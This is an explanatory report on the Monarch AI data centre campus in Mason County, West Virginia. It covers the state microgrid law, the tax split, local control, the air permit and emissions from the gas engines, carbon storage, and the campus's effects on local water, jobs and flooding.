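Morrisey credited House Bill 2014 when Nscale announced the Microsoft letter, according to WV News. The law cannot have drawn the project to Mason County, because Fidelis announced its plans for the site in 2023, two years before the law passed. It more likely kept the project there and made a large gas plant possible. Morrisey signed the bill in Point Pleasant, and the West Virginia Governor's Office described Monarch in *Governor Patrick Morrisey Signs Power Generation and Consumption and One Stop Shop* as a project the legislation was "designed to attract".

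### How the state certifies a project

House Bill 2014 revised a 2022 law that allowed only two microgrid districts in the state, according to The Intelligencer's *Site certification rules released for West Virginia's new data center microgrid law* (2025). The 2022 law also required the districts to use renewable power. The 2025 act removed that requirement, which would have kept Monarch from relying on gas engines.

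The current rules are in the West Virginia Legislature's *Certified Microgrid Development Program*, a section of the state code. The state's Secretary of Commerce may certify a district that would have a "significant and positive economic impact" and is necessary to attract at least two businesses. Electricity generated in the district must be used there or sold on the wholesale market, where power companies trade with each other. The limit of two districts still exists, but it does not apply if data centres that the law calls "high impact" use more than 70% of the electricity. Monarch should meet that condition easily, since it plans to have almost no other customers.

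A district can cover at most 2,250 acres, which must be nearly contiguous. Nscale gives the same figure for its site, and the limit probably explains why the 2,300 acres announced in 2025 became "up to 2,250" a year later. If Nscale needs more land to reach 8 gigawatts, it may have to apply for a second district.

The developer applies to the state with a "letter of intent", which is confidential, so residents cannot read it. This is a different kind of document from Microsoft's letter to Nscale. It must include the planned investment, evidence that the developer can pay, the generating capacity, the types of generator and any backup power needed from the local utility.

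Normally the developer must also spend at least 120 days trying to buy power from the local utility before applying. Districts planned to produce 300 megawatts or more are exempt, as are those that will have no utility connection after construction. Monarch is exempt on both grounds. The secretary's decision to certify a district is final.

The same official issues high impact data centres a separate certificate, which brings special tax rules. A project can hold either certificate before construction starts. Monarch has both, and Schulz (2026), in *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County*, counts it as the first of two certified data centres in the county.

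### The "first state-certified AI microgrid"

West Virginia law has no category for AI microgrids, so when Monarch's promoters call it the first state-certified AI microgrid, they can only mean that it was the first certified microgrid district planned for AI data centres. It was not the state's first microgrid district. When legislators passed the 2022 law, they had in mind a solar-powered district at Ravenswood, in neighbouring Jackson County, where a Berkshire Hathaway company planned to supply power to a titanium plant.

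Certification is also an economic decision. The tests cover jobs and investment, the size of the site and where the electricity goes, but not whether 864 engines can keep a data centre running.

Districts certified by 1 January 2024 are exempt from several of the provisions added in 2025, including a ban on negotiated payments in place of property tax on the power plant. Monarch might be one of these districts, because Fidelis announced its project in August 2023. The limit on exports and the rule protecting utility customers apply to all districts.

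### Selling power without a regulator

An ordinary electric utility in West Virginia needs the Public Service Commission's permission to build a power plant. The commission also sets the utility's rates and hears its customers' complaints. None of this applies to a company that supplies businesses inside a certified district, so if Anthropic thinks its electricity at Monarch is too expensive or unreliable, it has to rely on its contract with Nscale. That is reasonable between large companies with good lawyers, but it would not suit households.

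The developers have advertised the campus as America's "first AI-dedicated, unregulated electric utility", according to measuredai. "Unregulated" is an exaggeration, because the plant still needs environmental permits, and federal regulators would oversee any wholesale sales.

The law also protects the existing utilities' business. A district can serve only new demand, so a factory cannot move in to escape its current utility, and a company cannot expand in the district while cutting its power use elsewhere in the state.

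At most 10% of the electricity generated in the district can leave it, and only for the wholesale market. With the campus drawing its full 1.8 gigawatts, the limit works out as follows:

1.8 GW ÷ 0.9 = 2.0 GW generated

2.0 GW − 1.8 GW = 0.2 GW exported

The statute does not specify the period over which the 10% is measured. If the state measured it over a year, Nscale could export much more than 0.2 gigawatts on a few winter days when electricity is expensive and nothing the rest of the year.

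Exports cannot exceed one ninth of the power the district uses. A half-empty campus could therefore export only half as much as a full one, although it would have far more power to spare. Nscale could not rely on selling power to the grid if demand for computing fell.

For now, Nscale could not export electricity. measuredai quotes the air permit application as describing a plant that "will not be connected or capable of selling electricity" to the local grid.

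### Does off-grid power protect other customers?

Morrisey has promised that data centres will not raise West Virginians' electricity bills. For Monarch, this is mostly true as long as the campus stays off the grid, but it would be less certain if the campus connected. Residents are also less protected against higher gas bills.

Monarch has no connection to PJM, the regional grid, so it adds nothing to the cost of PJM's generating capacity or power lines. PJM is already short of future capacity. Connecting another 1.8 gigawatts of demand would have raised the price that all its customers pay for capacity, and might have required new power lines.

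Under the law, regulated electricity customers also may not bear any of the costs of power plants or lines that serve a microgrid district. The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* extends the protection to other utilities, but only for new property built "solely" to provide service within a district.

That word matters for the Prosperity Line, the gas pipeline to Monarch. Hope Gas also plans to serve other customers from it, so the company could argue that it did not build the line solely for the campus. The broader rule does not clearly help either, because it covers facilities for electricity. Whether Hope Gas's other customers pay for part of the pipeline may depend on its contract with Monarch and on the Public Service Commission.

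Neither rule covers the price of gas. Monarch would buy gas from the same regional market as the utilities that supply homes, and those utilities normally pass their gas costs on to customers. If Monarch and similar projects raised regional prices by 50 cents per million British thermal units, an average home with gas would pay about $33 more a year. The first phase alone is probably too small to raise prices that much, but the full 8-gigawatt campus might be large enough. Electricity bills could rise too, because gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity in PJM.

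For a later grid connection, a customer in a district can negotiate a special contract with the local utility for backup power. If the talks fail, the Public Service Commission has to set the terms within 90 days of a petition. Any demand the contract does not cover counts as interruptible, so the utility can cut it off first in a shortage.

Backing up the whole campus would take more power than the 1,200-megawatt plant that Mon Power and Potomac Edison are building could supply. The law would assign the cost of dedicated equipment to the district, but a new regional power line would serve many customers, and someone would have to decide Monarch's share of the cost. PJM also divides the cost of major lines among utilities in several states under federal rules, which a West Virginia statute cannot override.

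### Other large projects in the state

Project Tamarack, the second certified data centre in Mason County, would be much harder on the grid. Morrisey announced it on 3 September 2026 as a $12 billion investment by Starwood Digital Ventures, part of the Florida property firm Starwood Capital. Schulz's report makes it the sixth large data centre project in the state. It would stand about 20 miles north of Monarch and take 2.16 gigawatts from the existing grid, according to News From The States. (That is also exactly the combined output of Monarch's engines, so it is possible that someone has confused the two projects.)

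The two rules on customers' costs refer to microgrid districts. If Tamarack has only a data centre certificate, its neighbours would depend for protection on the Public Service Commission's ordinary rate decisions and the governor's promise. Attracting data centres could therefore weaken the argument that they don't affect other customers' costs.

Google plans a data centre at Buffalo in Putnam County, where the Prosperity Line begins. It will also use the grid and has arranged for 86 megawatts of solar power from neighbouring Kanawha County, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *What Are Data Centers?*. Google has not published the cost, but *West Virginia Treasury Analysis* (Muchow, 2026) assumes $7 billion.

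The developer Penzance Management plans 600 megawatts of computing on 548 acres at Falling Waters, in Berkeley County. The campus would cost $4 billion, according to *Morrisey announces $4 billion investment into data center for Berkeley County* (Dunlap, 2026), and Muchow adds another $6 billion for servers. Berkeley County is in the state's eastern tip, within commuting distance of northern Virginia, so this project probably has more to do with the crowded data center market there than with gas.

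### What counties and towns can no longer do

House Bill 2014 bars counties and towns from limiting a certified project "in any way". They cannot apply rules on zoning, noise, lighting or views to it, require building permits for it, or inspect it. The project must still follow the State Fire Commission's State Building Code.

Local governments keep some of their ordinary powers to tax and charge fees. A certified project pays property tax at the same rates as any other business, as well as local sales and business taxes where they exist. It also pays fees for services such as fire protection and ambulances. The 2025 act did not include county service fees, but legislators have since added them. In return, the project is entitled to the same police and fire protection as other businesses.

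Supporters think West Virginia needs uniform rules to win projects that could go to other states. In the release from the West Virginia Governor's Office, Morrisey predicted that the state would be the most attractive in the country to data centre developers, and that the law would help the United States compete with China in technology. He argued that the law, together with a second one to speed up permits, would let companies build quickly and create jobs. The statute's stated aims are to relieve unemployment and raise money for public services, and it provides for a "Data Economy Liaison" to help developers with sites and permits. Some legislators also argue that the state has to act while developers are interested, and that the risks are lower than their constituents fear, according to GovTech's *Some West Virginia Lawmakers Support Data Centers Amid Pushback* (2026).

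Opponents object mainly to the loss of local control. The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, a research group in Charleston, argues in *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025) that the law takes away nearly all local authority over projects that will change a community for decades. Schulz (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Increasingly Voice Opposition To Energy Projects* that both Republican and Democratic lawmakers spoke in June 2026 against data centre or power line projects that they thought took more from West Virginians than they gave back.

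Many rural counties in West Virginia had no zoning before 2025, so the law removed few of their existing rules. But it prevented them from writing new ones once a developer arrived, which took away most of their bargaining power over noise or water.

Putnam County has tried to set conditions for developers anyway. In September 2026, after Google announced its plans, the county commission signed a resolution stating that it expects developers to pay the full cost of their utilities, protect water and limit light and noise. The commission probably cannot enforce the resolution against a certified project, because the statute covers resolutions as well as ordinances.

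Johnson (2026), in *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*, interviewed Jordan Charbonneau, who lives with her husband on an off-grid farm in Putnam County. The pipeline to Monarch is due to cross their land. She called the resolution "a good sign" but had little faith that it would mean anything under state law. Her county is also at a financial disadvantage, because it gets the pipeline while Mason County gets the host county's share of Monarch's property tax.

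### Who gets the property tax

The split often given in press reports applies to only part of the tax. Of that part, 50% goes to cutting the state income tax, 30% to the host county, 10% to all counties and 5% to each of two state funds.

West Virginia has two main kinds of property tax. Elected officials set the regular levies each year, while voters approve excess levies for extra spending, mostly on schools. The split in the West Virginia Legislature's *Special Rules for Tax Distribution of High Impact Data Centers* applies only to regular levies on the increase in the property's value since before the project. Revenue from excess levies and from levies that repay local bonds stays in the county.

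The West Virginia Department of Commerce's *County-by-County Tax Distribution* puts 57.4% of a Mason County data centre's property tax under the formula. Each $100 of new tax would be divided like this:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Mason County schools, from excess and bond levies | $38.80 |
| State fund for reducing income tax | $28.70 |
| Mason County government, from the formula | $17.22 |
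| All 55 counties, by population | $5.74 |
| Mason County government, from excess and bond levies | $3.80 |
| Economic Enhancement Grant Fund | $2.87 |
| Electric Grid Stabilization and Security Fund | $2.87 |

About 60% would therefore stay in Mason County. The 70% state share that critics cite applies only in counties without excess levies, such as Tucker County, where residents have fought a proposed data centre.

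The schools' position is less secure than the table suggests. On average they receive nearly 59% of the regular levies in rural areas, but the formula gives them none of the increase. Their money from a data centre comes almost entirely from levies that voters must renew. Meadows (2026) reports in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers* that Mason County's voters renewed theirs in November 2026, and argues that this kind of revenue could help some counties keep schools open.

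The state also taxes computers lightly. It values qualifying equipment at 5% of its original cost but buildings at full value. At Berkeley County's tax rate, $1 billion of buildings would bring in about $14.5 million a year, and $1 billion of servers about $0.7 million. Muchow notes, however, that Ohio and Pennsylvania do not tax such equipment at all. Schulz reports that West Virginia also waives its 6% sales tax on computers and building materials for these businesses.

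One rule favours local governments by banning payments in lieu of taxes for certified data centres. A developer therefore cannot negotiate a smaller fixed payment with a county desperate for investment.

County officials opposed the split from the start. One told WV MetroNews (2025) that a $5 billion project might have brought a county commission $2 million to $3 million and its schools slightly more. She said that would be "a lot to a community", but she doubted it would transform the state.

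### Attempts to change the law

Legislators have so far left the main parts of House Bill 2014 in place. SB652, a proposal to give host counties 80% of the increase in regular levies, went to a committee in January 2026 and did not leave it (BillTrack50, *SB652*, 2026).

In February, the House of Delegates debated the Commerce Department's detailed rules for certification and voted down two amendments on local control and water, according to Coyne's *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control* (2026). Schulz (2026) reported that Laura Kimble, one of the few Republicans to vote against the rules, complained that the state had promised to deal with both subjects at this stage. The West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 4983* (2026) authorised the rules on 13 March, three days before Nscale announced its plans for Monarch, and amended them only by inserting the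 words "or access of water".

Opposition grew over the summer, and in August Morrisey and legislative leaders published seven principles for data centres, promising to protect utility customers and water and to give communities a voice. The plan also highlighted the income tax cuts that data centres would help pay for, according to Aton (2026) in *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new plan*. But some of the main principles have no legal force, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*, so a county could not sue a developer for ignoring them.

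A court challenge may be a more serious threat to the law. In July 2026 twelve residents of Warwood, a neighbourhood of Wheeling, sued to stop a data centre on the site of an old foundry, arguing that House Bill 2014 is unconstitutional. The state's attorney general, J.B. McCuskey, moved to defend the law within days (The Intelligencer, *Attorney General Intervenes in Suit Against Warwood Data Center Project*, 2026). By mid-October the developer had asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge had refused the residents extra time to gather evidence (The Intelligencer, *Silicon Foundation Moves to Dismiss Lawsuit Over Data Center Project*, 2026).

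The state constitution limits the state's own property tax to 1 cent per $100 of value, and the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy argues that the state cannot use the tax split to get around this limit by taking money from local levies. In Berkeley County, the income tax fund's half of the regular levies would be about 66 cents per $100. Muchow compares the formula to tax increment financing, an established method that diverts the growth in property tax to pay for infrastructure. The comparison is imperfect because tax increment financing normally pays for projects in the same area, while an income tax cut benefits people all over the state.

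Monarch is not part of the Warwood case. A ruling by a county court in Wheeling would not bind courts in Mason County, but one by the state's Supreme Court of Appeals would. If that court struck down only the tax split, Nscale's tax bill might hardly change, because the split determines who receives the money. Losing the protection from local rules would matter more to Nscale, since Mason County could then try to regulate a campus already under construction.

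## How much would the gas plant pollute?

Monarch's first gas plant could emit up to 11 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as 2.2 million American cars. That is roughly half as much per unit of electricity as a typical coal plant emits, but nearly 50% more than an efficient gas plant. Catalysts should keep its nitrogen oxide emissions low for a plant of this size, but it could still release about 300 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

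### The proposed limits

measuredai took the figures below from Nscale's air permit application to the DEP, the state's environmental regulator. They are in short tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Pollutant | Tons a year | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 506 | Form ozone and fine particles |
| Carbon monoxide | 1,044 | Reduces the oxygen in blood |
| Sulphur dioxide | 48 | Irritates the lungs |
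| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 39 | Heart and lung disease |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 620 | Cancer and other serious illness |
| Greenhouse gases, as carbon dioxide equivalent | 11 million | Climate change |

The application also gives two totals for volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone. One is 383 tons, and the other, for the federal ozone review, is 899 tons.

These figures are the plant's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year with its pollution controls working and within any limits in its permit. The application assumes that every gas engine runs for 8,725 hours, 35 short of a full year, and every emergency engine for 100 hours.

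Actual emissions would be lower, because the campus would draw at most 1.8 of the engines' 2.16 gigawatts. If emissions fell in proportion, greenhouse gas emissions would total about 9.2 million tons. The total would be 7.3 million if the campus averaged 80% of its peak demand, or slightly more because engines are less efficient below full power.

*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) makes the same distinction, between running at typical rates and at full capacity, for 99 planned plants. The gap is probably smaller at Monarch because it would be the only power supplier to computers that run day and night, while an ordinary gas plant may stand idle when demand is low or other power is cheaper.

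The application's figure for fine particles, 39 tons a year, looks surprisingly low. Average emission rates published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for this kind of engine would give about 800 tons, 20 times as much. Those averages are old and may be too high for a modern engine. The application's figure may also leave out particles that form only as the exhaust cools, which make up nearly all of the EPA's figure.

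### What the catalysts do

Each engine would have two kinds of catalyst in its exhaust. One, used for selective catalytic reduction, helps injected ammonia, or urea that turns into ammonia, convert nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The other, an oxidation catalyst, helps leftover oxygen convert carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and formaldehyde into carbon dioxide and water.

The stated reductions are very high, so even a small shortfall would noticeably increase emissions. If a catalyst removes 95% of a pollutant instead of 98%, two and a half times as much gets through. The last two columns below are rough estimates calculated backwards from the application's figures.

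| Pollutant | Stated reduction | Potential emissions (tons) | Without the catalyst | If the reduction were 3 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 98% | 506 | 25,000 | 1,300 |
| Carbon monoxide | 98% | 1,044 | 52,000 | 2,600 |
| Formaldehyde | 95% | 299 | 6,000 | 480 |

The estimates for nitrogen oxides are probably too high, because some of the 506 tons would come from the emergency diesels. The 48 large diesels could emit about 150 tons in 100 hours if they don't have catalysts.

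Catalysts work poorly until they are hot, and they wear out. Nscale would have to maintain them on 864 engines, some of which might start and stop often. Regulators usually check engines like these with occasional exhaust tests and continuous readings of the catalyst's temperature, which could miss a gradual decline in the catalyst's performance between tests. If too much ammonia is used, the excess escapes and can form fine particles in the air.

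Neither catalyst reduces carbon dioxide. The oxidation catalyst also destroys very little methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, because methane is much harder to break down than formaldehyde.

### Comparison with coal and turbines

To compare Monarch with other power plants, divide its greenhouse gases by the electricity it would generate:

2.16 GW × 8,725 hours ≈ 18.8 million MWh

11 million tons ÷ 18.8 million MWh ≈ 0.58 tons per MWh

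A useful comparison is the efficient combined-cycle gas plant that Moundsville Power designed for another site on the Ohio River in West Virginia. Its 2015 permit application lists emissions of 792 pounds, or 0.40 tons, per megawatt-hour.

| Plant | Tons per MWh | Tons a year for 18.8 million MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Typical American coal plant | About 1.1 | 21 million |
| Monarch | 0.58 | 11 million |
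| Moundsville combined-cycle design | 0.40 | 7.5 million |

Monarch's engines would emit more than the turbines partly because they burn more gas for the same electricity. At 8,500 British thermal units per kilowatt-hour, they would release about 0.50 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Most of the remaining 0.08 or 0.09 tons is probably methane that passes through the engines without burning. This "methane slip" is a known weakness of gas engines. It happens because some of the fuel gets trapped in crevices in the cylinder or sits near walls too cool for it to burn.

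Over a year, the gap comes to about 1.6 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. American regulators count a ton of methane as 28 tons of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over a century, so the gap would equal nearly 60,000 tons of methane, or just under 2% of the fuel. That rate is plausible for this type of engine. Methane breaks down within a few decades, so its effect is much stronger in the short term. Over 20 years, each ton counts as about 80 tons of carbon dioxide, which would raise the plant's total to about 14 million tons.

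The permit figures also leave out gas that leaks from wells and pipelines before it reaches Monarch. Each 1% that leaked would add about 0.9 million tons a year on the 100-year measure. Coal has a similar problem, because mines release methane too.

If Nscale expanded to 8 gigawatts with the same engines, the potential to emit would be about 41 million tons. Using turbines in the later phases would reduce that considerably.

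### Why Monarch counts as a major source

Under the federal Clean Air Act, most new plants are major sources if they could emit at least 250 tons a year of a common pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. For hazardous pollutants, the threshold is 10 tons a year of any one or 25 tons of all combined. Monarch could emit far more than these amounts, including about 30 times the threshold for formaldehyde. Its carbon dioxide does not affect its status, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source.

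A major source of common pollutants has to go through a federal review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration, which protects places where the air already meets national standards. The applicant must use the best available pollution controls, taking cost into account. It must also show with computer models that the new pollution, added to what is already in the air, would not break the standards. Regulators have generally not used this review to make a company build a different kind of plant, so the DEP is unlikely to tell Nscale to use turbines.

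The models matter because annual tons are a poor guide to what residents would breathe. A coal plant may release its exhaust from a chimney 1,000 feet high, while Monarch would have hundreds of much shorter stacks, so more of its pollution could reach the ground nearby. According to measuredai, the application groups the 864 stacks into about 240 combined sources. This grouping is worth checking because a combined plume is hotter and rises further in a model, which lowers the predicted pollution at ground level.

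Separate federal rules apply to engines at a major source of hazardous pollutants. New engines of this type must cut carbon monoxide by at least 93% or keep formaldehyde below a set concentration. Carbon monoxide serves as a stand-in for formaldehyde because the same catalyst removes both. Monarch's stated 98% reduction would comply.

Some developers avoid major-source status by accepting lower emission limits. Government Technology's *Acknowledging Opposition, West Virginia OKs Data Center* describes how a gas turbine plant for a data centre in Tucker County became a "synthetic minor" source this way. In its public notice, the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection put that plant's potential emissions at 99.35 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.70 tons of hazardous pollutants, just under the 100-ton and 10-ton thresholds for stricter rules. Monarch would emit far more, but it has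 to go through a more demanding review.

### The permit so far

Soon after Nscale applied in April 2026, Ross reported that the West Virginia Citizen Action Group, a campaign group, expected the DEP to take up to 90 days to write a draft permit, followed by 30 days for public comments. The federal EPA would also be involved. On that schedule, the comment period would have ended by late August.

The West Virginia DEP's decision on Monarch's permit was most likely still pending in late November, because the application was still on the department's public list and the DEP removes applications soon after issuing a permit. On 1 December Meadows, a commentator for WV MetroNews, described the DEP's review as preliminary. The review had found that the plant could meet the air quality rules.

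A preliminary finding of this kind comes with a long technical explanation. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (DEP)'s *Preliminary Determination/Fact Sheet* (2021) for a gas turbine plant in Monongalia County, for example, is 66 pages long. The DEP must then publish a notice with a deadline for comments and consider the comments before it decides.

Opposition alone is unlikely to stop the permit, because the DEP has to base its decision on whether the plant meets the rules. In the Tucker County case, it approved the plant after receiving 1,623 comments, most of them opposed. Detailed comments on the fine particles or the catalysts could have more effect, since the DEP could respond by tightening the limits or requiring more tests.

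Opponents cannot appeal to the state's Air Quality Board until the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) issues the permit. According to the DEP's *Construction Permit* (2025) for another data centre power plant, anyone whose interests a permit may affect can appeal, including people who commented on it.

Federal law gives a state one year to decide on a complete application from a major source. The decision on Monarch could therefore come as late as spring 2027, or later if the DEP did not consider the application complete at first. Caterpillar is due to deliver more than half of the engines by then.

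### The Sierra Club's ranking

In November 2026 the Sierra Club, a national environmental group, listed Monarch among the American data centres that could pollute the most. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) reported that the finding depends on the campus going ahead as planned.

Meadows says the ranking uses potential emissions, and he thinks it goes too far in comparing Monarch with other sites before Monarch opens. He argues that actual emissions will depend on how the plant operates, and that the Sierra Club leaves out the economic benefits. But he accepts that the emissions are serious and wants the state to explain how it will check and enforce the limits.

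His criticism of the method is only partly convincing. Nobody can measure emissions from a plant that has not been built, so people who want to influence its permit have to rely on estimates. The DEP also uses potential emissions to decide which rules apply. But they are misleading if readers take them as forecasts, or if the ranking compares one site's potential emissions with another's measured emissions.

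But Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, told the news site West Virginia Watch that Monarch's maximum emissions were similar to those of existing power plants, and in some cases lower. He also said the Sierra Club acknowledged limits to its study.

Whether Preservati is right depends on the pollutant. The state's large coal plants typically emit thousands of tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with 506 for Monarch, and the largest emit about as much carbon dioxide as Monarch would. But Monarch could emit 299 tons of formaldehyde a year, while a coal plant usually emits a few tons at most because its furnace burns the fuel more completely.

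Monarch appears to be large but not exceptional among gas plants planned for data centres. The Environmental Integrity Project's *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers* counts 143 gigawatts of such plants, with potential greenhouse gas emissions of 662 million tons a year. The average is 8.9 million tons per plant, and Monarch's first phase would be about a quarter above that. It could still rank near the top, because a few very large projects may raise the average and many of the plants may never open.

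Opponents of Monarch also worry about asthma and other lung diseases. According to Meadows, Preservati replied that West Virginians also suffer from obesity, heart disease and drug overdoses, and that better jobs would improve their health. Better jobs may well improve health, but the people who benefit will not necessarily be those who live closest to the engines.

Meadows quotes no response from Nscale. The company's main public answer to concerns about the climate is a plan to store carbon dioxide underground.

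### Could Nscale store the carbon dioxide?

Nscale has made no firm commitment to carbon storage. measuredai calls the company's storage plan aspirational and notes that it has no tonnage, timeline or operator. West Virginia law does not require Nscale to offset or capture the plant's emissions.

The idea comes from the site's earlier hydrogen project, which was to store about 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Monarch's potential to emit happens to be almost the same, at 11 million short tons (about 10 million tonnes) a year. But a hydrogen plant can produce a fairly concentrated stream of carbon dioxide, while the exhaust from a gas engine is only about 5% carbon dioxide. Nscale would have to collect exhaust from hundreds of stacks and separate the carbon dioxide from a much larger volume of nitrogen, oxygen and water vapour, which takes a lot of heat and electricity.

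Fidelis-Capio Sequestration, an affiliate of Fidelis, is an obvious candidate to run the storage. Its president, Pete Hollis, presented the Mason County campus to state legislators, according to the Pulitzer Center. Nscale has not announced that it bought Fidelis-Capio.

Another Fidelis subsidiary, MGS CNP 1, does have a permit for a nearby plant with carbon capture. It would burn biomass, such as wood, and store the carbon dioxide, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet*. The company applied in February 2025, and the department (2025) accepted comments until 8 October. The department approved the plant in November despite opposition from residents and environmental groups, the West Virginia Press Association reported.

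This biomass plant could at best offset some of the emissions from Monarch's engines; it would not capture any of them. Trees absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so burning the wood and storing the resulting carbon dioxide can remove carbon from the atmosphere overall, provided new trees replace the old ones. The permit covers air pollution from the plant but does not authorise injecting carbon dioxide underground.

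The operator needs a "Class VI" well permit to inject the carbon dioxide underground. In early 2025 the EPA gave West Virginia the authority to issue these permits itself, which may speed up approval. The applicant still has to show that the rock can hold the gas, that the gas will not reach drinking water, and that there is money to monitor the site long after injection ends. A good well can take around a million tonnes a year, so Monarch would need about ten wells, or more if the rock is less suitable.

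From 2009 to 2011, the utility American Electric Power tested carbon storage in Mason County. It captured carbon dioxide at its Mountaineer coal plant in New Haven and injected about 37,000 tonnes into the rock there. Monarch could emit that much in 32 hours. American Electric Power planned a larger project of about 1.5 million tonnes a year but shelved it in 2011, partly because it did not expect regulators to let it recover the cost from customers.

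A federal tax credit now pays $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide stored. Capturing 90% of Monarch's potential emissions would earn about $765 million a year, but capture at gas plants usually costs around $85 per tonne or more, so Nscale would probably need a customer willing to pay extra for cleaner computing.

### Whose emissions would they be?

The engines' emissions would count as Scope 1 (direct) for Nscale and Scope 3 (from suppliers) for a customer that rents computing capacity. Microsoft has reportedly left the project, so this matters most for Anthropic, whose third of the first phase would account for about 3.7 million tons of the potential emissions each year.

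The same tons could appear in several other companies' accounts. NVIDIA's Scope 3 emissions would normally include those from the electricity its chips use over their lifetime. An investor such as Aker would usually count emissions in proportion to its stake. For Aker's 22.7% of Nscale, that would be about 2.5 million tons a year. This double counting is deliberate, because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies follow, is designed to show each company the emissions it could influence. Scope 3 figures from different companies therefore should not be added together.

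A lease could make the emissions less visible by moving the customer's share to Scope 2 (purchased energy), which companies can report in two ways. The first method uses the emissions of the actual power supply, and the second accounts for certificates that the company buys from wind or solar farms. A customer with enough certificates could probably report almost no emissions from its electricity under the second method, even though gas engines next door would supply all of it.

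Customers that rent computing have less opportunity to do this, but their Scope 3 figures are often incomplete or rely on rough averages. A California law would require large companies doing business there to report Scope 3 emissions from 2027, if it survives a court challenge. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, would then need figures from Nscale on how much power its computers use and how much the engines emit.

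## What would Mason County gain and lose?

Mason County could collect new tax from Monarch worth several times what its government now spends, and Nscale expects to create about 700 permanent jobs. The county would lose farmland along the Ohio River, and residents would live beside a very large gas plant. The gains are company estimates and depend on Nscale finishing the campus, but neighbours have already had dust and floodwater since the spring of 2026.

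### Taxes and jobs

Nscale forecasts more than $80 million a year in new tax revenue from a campus costing over $20 billion, according to measuredai. Nscale expects $40 million of that to go to Mason County's schools, $9 million to county services and infrastructure, $23 million to cuts in the state income tax, and $8 million to water and power improvements. The schools and the county would receive about $49 million a year, or nearly $2,000 per resident.

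Nscale expects thousands of temporary construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones in the first phase. *AI data center aims for 2027 launch* (Hamilton, 2026) put the number of permanent jobs at 700.

| | Nscale's projection | Mason County now (rough estimate) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| School budget | $40 million a year | $50 million a year | 80% |
| County government budget | $9 million a year | $10 million a year | 90% |
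| Jobs | 700 permanent | 10,000 residents in work | 7% |

The county estimates assume a little under 4,000 pupils, at a typical West Virginia cost of about $14,000 each, and a county government of ordinary size for 25,000 people.

Nscale's tax revenue total is plausible and may be cautious. At Berkeley County's tax rate, $20 billion of buildings taxed at full value would bring in about $290 million a year. Nscale's much lower figure suggests it expects the state to treat most of the campus as lightly taxed equipment.

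The division of the money is less certain. Under the state's published split for Mason County, the schools would get about $31 million of $80 million, and the county government would get about $17 million. The county as a whole would get about what Nscale has forecast, but the schools would get $9 million less.

None of these figures is a commitment, and Nscale would owe property tax only on what it builds and installs. West Virginia assesses property each July for the following year's tax, so if Nscale finishes the first phase in the first half of 2028, the first full tax bill would probably be due in autumn 2029.

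The 700 jobs would matter in a county this size, although some of the staff would commute from neighbouring counties or from Ohio, just across the river. At an assumed average salary of $80,000, the 700 employees would earn about $56 million a year in total, only slightly more than the county's expected share of the tax. There are more construction jobs, but most will disappear when the buildings are complete. Jenkins (2026) reported in *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* that Nscale was still hiring for the site in September.

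### Water

Nscale would fill Monarch's closed cooling loops once and then only top them up, according to measuredai. The gas engines would have their own dry radiators.

Nscale's choice of dry cooling removes what could have been the largest local objection to the campus, its water use. Many data centres use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Removing 1.8 gigawatts of heat that way would take about 17 million gallons a day, about as much as 200,000 people use at home.

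Nscale has publicly promised that Monarch "will not use Mason County's drinking water supply for cooling operations". The promise covers only the use of drinking water for cooling. Fidelis, the site's original developer, advertised "industrial water access to enable large-scale operations", so the campus would still use some water from another source. Likely uses include filling the cooling loops, supplying the fire pumps and controlling dust. The amount is unclear, but it should be far less than cooling towers would need.

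The county is nevertheless preparing to enlarge its water system. It has studied doubling the capacity of the Lakin Water Treatment Plant and identified five projects in a $68.3 million plan, which would cost about $2,700 per resident. If Nscale keeps its promise, the extra drinking water would serve mainly workers, new homes and other businesses. If the county borrowed the money and the expected growth didn't come, its existing water customers could have to repay the debt.

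Pollution may be a bigger risk to the drinking water than the campus's water use. The site lies inside the protection areas for the Point Pleasant and Mason County Public Service District water systems, and the state already classes the local watershed as impaired. The campus would store diesel for its emergency engines and chemicals for its exhaust catalysts, so a leak could affect the drinking water even if Monarch took none from the public supply.

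### Dust, mud and flooding

Construction began in April 2026 beside a subdivision called Meadowlands Estates, whose residents soon complained about dust. A state inspector who visited on 5 May recorded "large dust clouds". Between late April and the end of May, the state also received complaints about flooding and the silt fences, fabric barriers meant to keep loose soil on a building site.

Later that spring, heavy rain washed muddy water off the site and into at least five homes, according to Mountain Media's *Time to sell?*. Clearing a site makes such flooding more likely because bare, compacted ground absorbs much less rain than a field. An inch of rain on the power plant's 80.8-acre pad alone comes to about 2.2 million gallons. Builders normally dig ponds and channels to hold runoff and release it slowly.

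The DEP found that rain had overwhelmed the site's stormwater and erosion controls, which contributed to the flooding and left sediment in the neighbourhood (Schulz, *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding*, July 2026). The department ordered Nscale to repair and strengthen the controls immediately.

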